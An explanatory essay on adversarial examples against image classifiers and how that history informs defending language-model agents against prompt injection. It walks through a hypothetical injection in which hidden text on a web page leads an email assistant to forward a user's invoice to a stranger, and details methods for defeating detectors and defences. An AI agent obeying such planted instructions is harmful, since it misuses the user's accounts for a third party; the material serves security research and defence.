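# Adversarial examples in image classification as the precedent for securing language-model agents

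## What are adversarial examples and prompt injection?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, usually by a change that a person would not notice. In the standard case, a few faint changes to the pixels in a photograph of a cat make an image classifier label it as something else. Prompt injection is a newer attack that targets language models that read outside content and act for a user, for instance by sending email or operating a browser. The attacker places instructions in a web page, message or file that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of, or as well as, the user's request.

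Adversarial examples have been studied for much longer than prompt injection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) mention attacks on spam filters from 2004 and credit two groups with independently finding an effective way to construct adversarial examples against neural networks in 2013. They also report that researchers often published defences they had tested only against fairly weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke them. People who now defend agents against prompt injection look to that history for guidance, mostly about what to avoid.

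### A cat labelled guacamole

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Google's Inception v3, the classifier in the best-known example, takes a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness, so the image is a list of 268,203 numbers. From these the classifier computes 1,000 probabilities, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. The computation uses millions of other numbers, called weights, which are set during training.

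Training measures error with the loss, a single number that is large when the output is badly wrong and close to zero when it is right. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the desired label. The loss is about 4.6 if that probability is 1% and about 0.01 if it is 99%.

The gradient is the direction in which a small change most increases the loss. To train a classifier, engineers compute the gradient with respect to the weights and move the weights slightly in the opposite direction, repeating this on many labelled pictures. They can also compute the gradient with respect to a picture's pixels. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, describes an attack as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

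His example is a photograph of a tabby cat, which the classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After the attack, the picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives figures for an attack of this kind, which makes Inception v3 classify a picture of a cat as guacamole, an arbitrarily chosen target. The perturbation bound, written ε, limits the change in each brightness value to 2/255 of its range, or less than 1%. The attacker tries to reduce the loss, which here measures how far the model's output is from "guacamole". After ten steps the loss is 4.19, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.5% for guacamole. It falls to 0.58 (about 56%) after twenty steps and to 0.0089 (99%) after a hundred.

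When the research group labsix slightly rotated its altered cat image, the classifier went back to calling it a tabby cat. Camera shake and varying angles outside the laboratory don't eliminate the problem, however, because an attacker who expects rotation can allow for it. The group's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) also presents a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 labelled a rifle from every viewpoint.

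*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines adversarial examples in two ways. The broad definition, which the paper calls correct but hard to formalise, is any input crafted to fool a neural network. The narrow definition is an input x′ that the model misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε of an ordinary input x, where ε limits how much the attacker may change. This definition is easy to formalise but incomplete.

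Most research on images adopted the narrow definition because a small bound on changes to the image more or less guarantees that the right answer stays the same. An attacker who replaces the cat with a dog has achieved nothing, because the right answer has changed too. However, a classifier could withstand every change within the bound and still fail on an altered image outside it.

### An invoice forwarded to a stranger

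A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text so far, which is called its context. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the context as one continuous stream that holds the developer's instructions, the user's requests, any retrieved documents and the model's own earlier output. Tags mark the source of each part.

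An agent is a program built around such a model. It sends the model a context, processes the output, and adds the results to the next context. The model only writes text, but some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format that the program carries out, such as opening a page or sending a message.

Suppose a carpenter asks her AI email assistant to look up delivery times on a timber merchant's web page and send them to a customer. Anyone can comment at the bottom of the page, and a stranger has left a comment in very pale type asking any email assistant that opens the page to forward the latest invoice to the stranger's email address.

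The program begins with a context that contains the developer's instructions, a list of tools and the carpenter's request. The model responds with a tool call to open the page. The program fetches the page and adds its text, including the comments, to the context with a tag for tool output. The pale type hides the stranger's comment from human visitors, but the model receives only the characters. The context now contains two requests, one from the carpenter and one from the stranger. If the attack fails, the model writes only the message about delivery times. If it succeeds, the model first produces a call to search the mailbox for the latest invoice, then a call to send that invoice to the stranger, and then the message to the customer. The program carries out all of these under the carpenter's login, so they look normal at the mail server. Because the customer gets an answer, the carpenter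 has no reason to check further.

Prompt injection doesn't require an attacker to break into anything. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models are vulnerable because they only predict the next token and have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He compares a model to a deputy whom an outsider can persuade to misuse someone else's authority, and he calls it "inherently confusable". Tags that label text, for example as tool output, are meant to supply the missing boundary. The agent is supposed to treat text tagged as tool output as information and never as a command, but Ye and colleagues found that models often go by how a passage sounds rather than by its tag.

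*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant.

### Who attacks whom

Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets a model to break its developer's rules, for example by coaxing a chatbot into giving a recipe for a weapon. The attacker in a prompt injection is instead a third party, whose target is usually the user.

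The vocabulary is not settled. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack by the user "direct prompt injection" and one by a third party "indirect prompt injection". The techniques also overlap, since wording that gets past a model's safety training may help a planted instruction succeed.

Still, the difference has practical consequences, one of which Willison describes in his collected posts, *Prompt injection* (2025). A company might buy a detector (a separate model that screens text for attacks) that was trained on jailbreaks. It may well catch a request for napalm, but it may also let through a request to forward the latest sales figures, because those words contain nothing harmful. The same goes for the carpenter's invoice. She might ask her assistant to forward it on any working day, and the request is an attack only because it came from someone else.

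The image attack and the agent attack compare as follows.

| | Adversarial example against an image classifier | Prompt injection against an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label, sometimes one particular wrong label | An action or answer that the user did not ask for |
| What the attacker controls | The pixels of an image, in most research within a bound such as 8/255 | Text in a page, email or file that the agent reads, with no agreed bound on wording |
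| What counts as success | The classifier gives a wrong label to an image that still looks right to a person | The agent does what the attacker wanted, for example sends the invoice |
| Who bears the harm | Whoever relies on the label; in the case of the cat, nobody | Usually the user, whose files and accounts the agent can reach |

The difference in control matters most for research. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the bound on pixel changes gave researchers the same small problem, so they could compare defences. Prompt injection has no such standard problem, but a successful attack can be quite easy to recognise, for example by checking whether the agent sent the email.

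### How researchers measure an attack

Whether a defence works depends on the assumed attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the carpenter's case, the attacker might want an invoice, know that some visitors to the page use mail assistants but not which ones, and be able to add a comment to the page but not alter her request or the assistant's software.

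Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, as Athalye did for his cat image. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access to a company's model, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers assume it to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

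A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, by someone who knows how it works. Suppose the developer of the mail assistant blocks every page that contains certain suspicious phrases, then tests the block on fifty recorded attacks that all use those phrases. The block will stop all fifty, but this shows very little, because an attacker who knows about the blocked phrases can ask for the invoice in other words. David C warns that the number of possible rewordings is infinite.

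The usual score for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of inputs they still label correctly under attack. Carlini's talk describes a defended classifier that labeled 92% of ordinary images correctly, but 5% once he attacked it. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack could cause more errors.

The usual score for agents is the attack success rate, which researchers calculate in different ways. Some report the share of attempts that succeed. Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets, ran 100 attacks, and counted a success whenever the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, on which 26% succeeded. Other researchers report the share of test scenarios, and count a scenario as a successful attack if any attempt in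 it succeeds.

An attack's success rate per attempt can be much lower than its chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once. Assuming independence can overstate the attacker's chances, because a model that ignores a comment once may ignore the same comment every time. But attackers can vary their wording, and many of them can keep trying.

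By these measures the record in vision is poor. Carlini counts more than nine thousand papers in ten years and very limited progress, on a problem that he thinks any five-year-old can solve. Agents will not necessarily fare as badly. Carlini allows that text may be easier to defend than images because it offers an attacker fewer possible inputs, though he expects it to be much harder to tell whether a defence has worked. Developers can also assume that an agent's model will sometimes fail and restrict what it can do when that happens, which would do little for a classifier. For example, a mail assistant is safer if it needs the carpenter's approval to send anything to a new address, however easily its model is fooled.

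The historical question is why research on image classifiers that mistook cats for guacamole became the precedent for securing software that handles people's mail, and the practical question is which of its lessons hold for agents. Both depend on what went wrong in vision, where, oddly, changing pixel brightness by less than one per cent was enough to make a classifier mislabel an image.

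## Why can a tiny change fool an image classifier?

Spammers learned to get past filters long before anyone fooled an image classifier. They disguised the words that a filter counts against a message, or padded the message with words from ordinary mail. Early research on such evasion dealt mainly with linear filters, which give each word a weight and add up the weights, so enough ordinary words will outweigh the suspicious ones. It was less obvious that a similar trick would work on a neural network, which has many layers of computation between the input and the answer, but in 2013 two groups found that it did.

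### The discoveries of 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later. The detectors counted occurrences of about 100 keywords in a file's structure. Deleting a keyword can corrupt the file, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, and chose them by following the gradient of the detector's score. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who couldn't see inside the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real detector, then attacking the substitute.

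Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool. Their score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack could continue, which showed that the flat score had only hidden the weakness.

Nobody looks at keyword counts, so whether a person would notice the change was not a question in these attacks. It became one with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. Their targets included AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, and small networks that read handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They found a suitable change for every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average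 change over 64 images was about 0.65% of the brightness range, and the network labelled all the altered photographs they published "ostrich".

In one comparison, a network still classified 51% of digits correctly after random noise had made them almost unreadable to people. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size.

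Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets", scattered among ordinary images like the rational numbers among the reals. Every image would have a pocket close by, but a random change would almost never land in one. This fits the noise experiment, but it doesn't easily explain why many of their altered images also fooled networks they had not been made for. There is no obvious reason why separately trained networks should have pockets in the same places.

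### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. Take a classifier that works like the old spam filters and gives an image the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a brightness value and each w its weight. An attacker who may change every brightness value by at most ε can move a single term by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term then moves the same way, and the total change is

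ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the mean absolute weight. The bound on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and m is 0.01. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, so the score can move by about 0.96. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the score can move by about 47. If the score is converted to a probability with the logistic function, as is usual, a score of 5 means 99.3% confidence in the right label. An attack that lowers the score by these amounts reduces that confidence to 98.3% for the small image and nearly zero for the large one.

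Noise changes the same sum very little because most of the effects cancel when each brightness value goes up or down at random. If all the weights have size 0.01, random changes of 8/255 typically move the large image's score by about 0.12, nearly 400 times less than the attack does.

*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects to this argument because the ordinary score also grows with the number of inputs, so a fixed ε may not be enough to overturn it. This is a fair caution about the figure of 47, which assumes that the mean weight stays at 0.01 in the larger image and matters only if the original score is modest. But the paper also concludes that linear models have no adversarial examples, and experiments contradict this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of those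 attacked with an ε of 0.25, which people could still read easily.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that although deep networks are not linear, engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Near a given image, the network's loss should then behave much like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights.

### How attackers search for the change

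If that is right, a single step should be enough. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced to test the idea, computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and moves every brightness value by the full ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. With an ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, this made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

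One step is crude, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π returns any brightness value that has strayed outside the bound to the nearest permitted value. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss, unless it aims at a chosen label, as the guacamole attack did.)

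Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A brightness value of 100 can then end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack begins at a random point within that range, say 105. If the gradient is positive, the value goes to 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection puts it back to 108. By the following step, thousands of other values have also changed, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative, in which case it drops to 106. A one-step attack cannot make such corrections. The difference is clearest on a network with some protection. One that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacks kept 56.1% accuracy against a single step and 45.8% against twenty.

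A climb of this kind could get stuck on a low peak of the loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several images from 100,000 random starting points. The climbs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. If they are right, the method is a reasonable standard test.

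Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of fixing ε and doing as much damage as possible, their attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label t. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and f measures how far the target label is from winning. For f they took the highest score of any other label minus the score of t, or zero once t is ahead. If "cat" scores 9 and "guacamole" 2, f is 7. When guacamole overtakes cat, f falls to zero, and from then on the attack has no reason to do anything except shrink the change. The constant c sets the balance between the two aims. If it is too small the attack never succeeds, and if it is too large the change is bigger than necessary, so the attack tries a series of values.

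The scores in f are the raw ones that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. A confident classifier's probabilities barely change when the image changes slightly, so they give an attacker very little gradient to work with. Carlini and Wagner got Inception v3 to mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record.

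### Why an attack on one model works on another

These methods need the model's gradients, which an outsider rarely has. An outsider can instead train a substitute model and use its gradients, as Biggio and colleagues did with their substitute detector. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another.

To test whether changes that fool one network also fool another, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The smallest changes that fooled the first network on every test image fooled the second on only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. But when they enlarged the changes by more than half, the second network got 43% wrong, while noise of the new size still caused errors on under 3%. So an attacker who relies on transfer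 needs to be able to make changes larger than the minimum that fools the first network.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear argument to explain transfer. Networks trained for the same task learn roughly the same weights, so changing an image in a direction that causes errors in one network tends to cause errors in the other. To check this, they looked at altered digits that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier got wrong. The two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A third classifier, which was much less linear, agreed with the deep network on 54.3% of their shared mistakes.

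*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) likewise finds that transfer depends on how closely the two models' gradients align, and that attacks built on a simpler substitute can transfer better. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used substitute models to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without access to their internals. However, the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that, in tests on large models, making the second model misclassify an image was easy, but making it give a particular wrong label was much harder.

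An attacker doesn't need access to the image file either. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) describe how they made the 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 classified as a rifle. At each step they rendered the turtle's surface pattern in a batch of random poses, distances and lighting conditions, with simulated camera noise and printing errors, and then adjusted the pattern to raise the average log-probability of "rifle" across the batch. They photographed the finished turtle 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, a turtle in 2, and something else in 16. The more conditions a pattern has to work under, the larger the change to it generally has to be.

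### What the classifier has learned

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, and there is direct evidence for it in deep networks. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an original image to its altered version, the target label's raw score rose almost linearly. But Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed against the gradient at the original image. The match with that gradient got worse as they allowed larger changes. Linearity also doesn't explain why a network gives weight to patterns that look like noise to us.

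Another explanation starts from geometry. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to any given equator, so most points on the sphere are near even a fairly small region. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) applies this to the task of telling two concentric spheres apart. It proves that if a classifier gets any small constant fraction of points wrong, adversarial changes of size proportional to 1/√n exist, where n is the number of dimensions. In the experiments, typical points were close to a misclassified one even when the classifier got fewer than one in ten million wrong.

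If this explains real images too, a classifier's errors under random noise should predict how far away its adversarial examples are. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the predicted distance with the distance to the nearest error found. These were 0.081 and 0.159 in one case and 0.246 and 0.189 in another, which is quite close for so simple a model. But photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the geometric effect probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The effect also doesn't obviously explain why two networks should make the same mistake.

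Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the noise-like patterns carry real information. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Ears and tails are presumably both useful and robust. They claimed that photographs also contain many features that are useful but not robust, which people don't use but classifiers learn because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

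In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a label at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label. They then relabeled the image to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabeled, with a dog marked "cat" and a ship marked "frog". They trained a new classifier on this dataset alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

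If the alterations were quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have scored about 10%, the expected result of guessing among ten classes. It scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a classifier trained normally. In a harder version, each class was given another class's label. For example, all dogs might be labelled "cat" and all cats "frog", so a classifier that learned from the visible animals would be consistently wrong on the test. The classifier trained on these labels still scored 43.7%.

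I know of no way to get this result from pockets or from geometry alone.

The alterations must contain something that also helps to identify real dogs and cats. This also suggests why attacks transfer from one network to another, since separate networks trained on similar photographs tend to find the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network designs on the relabelled images from the harder version. Transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

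The result doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built some that don't transfer and that teach a new classifier nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. People may also be able to perceive the features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the machine's label well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw.

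The explanations conflict only partly. A network can learn useful but fragile patterns and respond to them almost linearly, in a space with so many dimensions that a misclassified input is always nearby. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests another possible cause. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can therefore affect a target feature by slightly changing many unrelated features that overlap with it. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability. The evidence for real image classifiers is indirect, because nobody can yet vary superposition in them and measure the effect.

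Gorton and Lewis also note that no explanation has won wide acceptance. Defenders have had to work without one, even though the right explanation affects which defences make sense. One early defence, defensive distillation, trained a second network to imitate the first in the hope of reducing overfitting. This makes sense if adversarial examples lie in blind spots caused by overfitting. Carlini and Wagner remark that the defence's failure is less surprising if adversarial examples come from nearly linear behaviour instead.

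## Why did the early defences fail?

Researchers usually judged their own early defences by whether known attacks still worked. But an attack can fail because its search doesn't find adversarial examples, even when many exist. Most of the defences that other researchers examined closely between 2016 and 2018 had disrupted the search without removing the adversarial examples.

### Defensive distillation

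A classifier's last step turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of label i. The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even.

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature, then used its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. An image of a 7 might be labelled "60% seven, 40% one". They set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network. The softer labels were meant to stop it from fitting its training images too tightly, so that small changes to an image would affect its output less.

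The results of defensive distillation looked excellent. On a network for MNIST digits, the defence cut the success rate of an attack aimed at chosen wrong labels from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Papernot and colleagues attributed this to the gradients, which had shrunk by a factor of as much as 10³⁰. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

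The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the missing gradients to the size of the network's scores. Training at T = 100 divides the scores by 100, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger to compensate. The average total size of the scores was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When T is set back to 1 after training, these larger scores are no longer divided.

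Suppose "seven" leads "one" by 8 points in the ordinary network. The probability of "one" is then about 0.03%, which still gives an attacker a gradient. If the lead is 800 points, the probability is about 10⁻³⁴⁷. The usual 32-bit format can't hold a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

The remedy was to divide the scores by 100 again before computing the probabilities. This doesn't change which score is highest, so an image that fools the network with the division also fools it without the division. With this and two smaller adjustments, the old attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The adjusted attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so distillation had apparently added no protection.

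In their longer 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked the raw scores directly and succeeded on every image. The original tests had seemed to support the defence strongly, because raising the temperature from 1 to 100 steadily reduced the attack's success on digits from 91% to 0.5%. With the new attack, the size of the change needed had almost no relation to the temperature (a correlation of −0.05), so a higher temperature had only made the old attack fail more often.

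An attacker could also avoid the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, adjusted them until that network was very confident in the wrong label, and found that they transferred to the distilled one. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes another successful black-box attack, which used the fast gradient sign method. Researchers call the underlying fault gradient masking, in which the network has no useful gradients but still has adversarial examples. However, even with full access to a distilled network, the fast gradient sign method still fails after the scores are divided, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

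### Ten detectors

A defender who can't get a network to label altered images correctly might instead try to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it was trained but has to build a substitute.

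Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. The designers had often tested with weak attacks. One detector, which uses the outputs of the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial images made by simple methods. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

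Some detectors did better on handwritten digits. One, a separate neural network trained to tell altered digits from ordinary ones, caught 98% of those made by an attacker unaware of it. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner joined the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with one extra label, "attack". The ordinary labels keep their scores. The extra label gets the score

(D + 1) × (the highest ordinary score),

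where D is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an image. If D is above zero, "attack" beats every ordinary label. If D is below zero, it loses.

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to read a 7 as a 1, and has reached an image on which "one" scores 12 and "seven" scores 9. This image already fools the classifier, but the detector's output, D, is 0.5, so "attack" scores 18 and wins. The search continues along the gradient of the joint classifier, which now includes the detector's gradient. Once D falls to −0.25, "attack" scores 9 and "one" wins with 12. The classifier then reads the digit as a 1, and the detector does not flag it.

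Attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector worked on every digit, and the average change to the image was only about 13% larger than without the detector. The detector is also a neural network with adversarial examples, and the attacker can adjust 784 pixels to fool both networks at once. Keeping the inner-layer detector secret helped little, because an attacker who trained a substitute on separate data got 84% of altered images past the real one, and 98% after making somewhat larger changes.

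Other detectors relied on statistical differences between altered and ordinary images, but one of these differences was an artifact of the dataset. MNIST digits are centred in a square, so the pixels near its edge are almost always exactly zero. Attacks usually change those pixels slightly, and a detector that looked for unusual patterns in the image was in effect detecting those changes. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank margin. Another detector used the network's last hidden layer to measure how closely an image resembled the training images with the same label. By this measure, 80% of the altered CIFAR-10 images looked more typical than the originals.

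The best of the ten detectors used randomness. It ran the classifier 30 times on each image with different units switched off, and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's joint attack failed against it, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly good defence. But they found that the measure of variation was built from probabilities, whose size changes so sharply that the attack could not balance fooling the classifier with evading the detector. They then took a set of networks, each with a fixed choice of units switched off, and searched for an image that all of them gave the target label, because agreement among the networks leaves little variation to detect. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than before, though people still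 could not see them.

Five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection against an attacker who knew about them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

### Nine defences at one conference

By 2018 most designers knew that they had to test against an attacker with full access to the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that were claimed to withstand such an attacker and had been accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

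| Defence | What it does | Why the gradient fails | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from an image's distances to its neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, rounds or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | 0% |
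| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more typical ones | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one that a generator can produce | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the classifier on attacks | It doesn't | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks made against an earlier model | It doesn't | 15% |

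The table isn't a ranking, because the defences were tested on different images and with different bounds. Defense-GAN's 55% is for handwritten digits, which are much easier to defend than photographs, while adversarial training kept 47% on CIFAR-10 photographs with a bound of about 8/255. Where designers had combined a method with adversarial training, the figures leave out the adversarial training. The neighbour-distance detector was proposed only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, though it seemed hard to evade.

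### Rounding, randomness and long computations

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no usable slope. In the simplest case, the defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the classifier. A value of 107 becomes 96, and so does 106 or 108. Because such small changes don't affect the output, the gradient is zero, except where the rounded value jumps, as it does from 96 to 128 at 112. At those points the gradient doesn't exist. Projected gradient descent moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so when the gradient is zero it stays where it started.

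If g is the rounding and f the classifier, the chain rule gives the slope of f(g(x)) for a single pixel as

f′(g(x)) · g′(x).

The first factor is usable, but g′(x) is zero, so the product is zero too. Because g(x) is always close to x, the attacker can treat g as if it left the pixel unchanged and replace g′(x) with 1. The attack still rounds the image when it runs the classifier forwards, and uses the replacement only when it computes the gradient backwards. Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

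Suppose the substitute gradient for the pixel at 107 is positive and the attack moves in steps of 2. The first two steps take the pixel to 109 and then 111, and the classifier still receives 96. The third takes it to 113, and the classifier receives 128. The classifier's input has changed by 32, although the pixel has changed by only 6, which is within a bound of 8.

Rounding may not even make the attacker's task harder. If brightness values are spread evenly, a quarter of the pixels that an attacker wants to brighten are within 8 of the point where the rounded value jumps. Each of these moves by 32 and the rest don't move, so the average change is 8, the same as without rounding. The attacker can therefore shift the score of a classifier that adds up weighted brightness values by about as much as before.

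The same substitution also works for steps more complex than rounding. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of JPEG compression, where compressing and decompressing a picture returns nearly the same picture. The input transformations in the ICLR study included JPEG compression and rounding. The strongest of them had kept accuracy above 60% in the designers' tests, but its accuracy then fell to zero.

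Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute because its output doesn't look like its input. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Their attack reduced the accuracy the designers had reported from 50% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 80% to 30% with it. That 30% is worse than adversarial training alone, probably because the designers had trained the classifier only on a weak attack.

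Defences that make random choices each time they process an image have stochastic gradients. One such defence randomly resized each image and placed it at a random position within a slightly larger frame, with more than 12,000 possible results. The gradient for one result is a poor guide to the gradient for the next. The designers' strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of these results, reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

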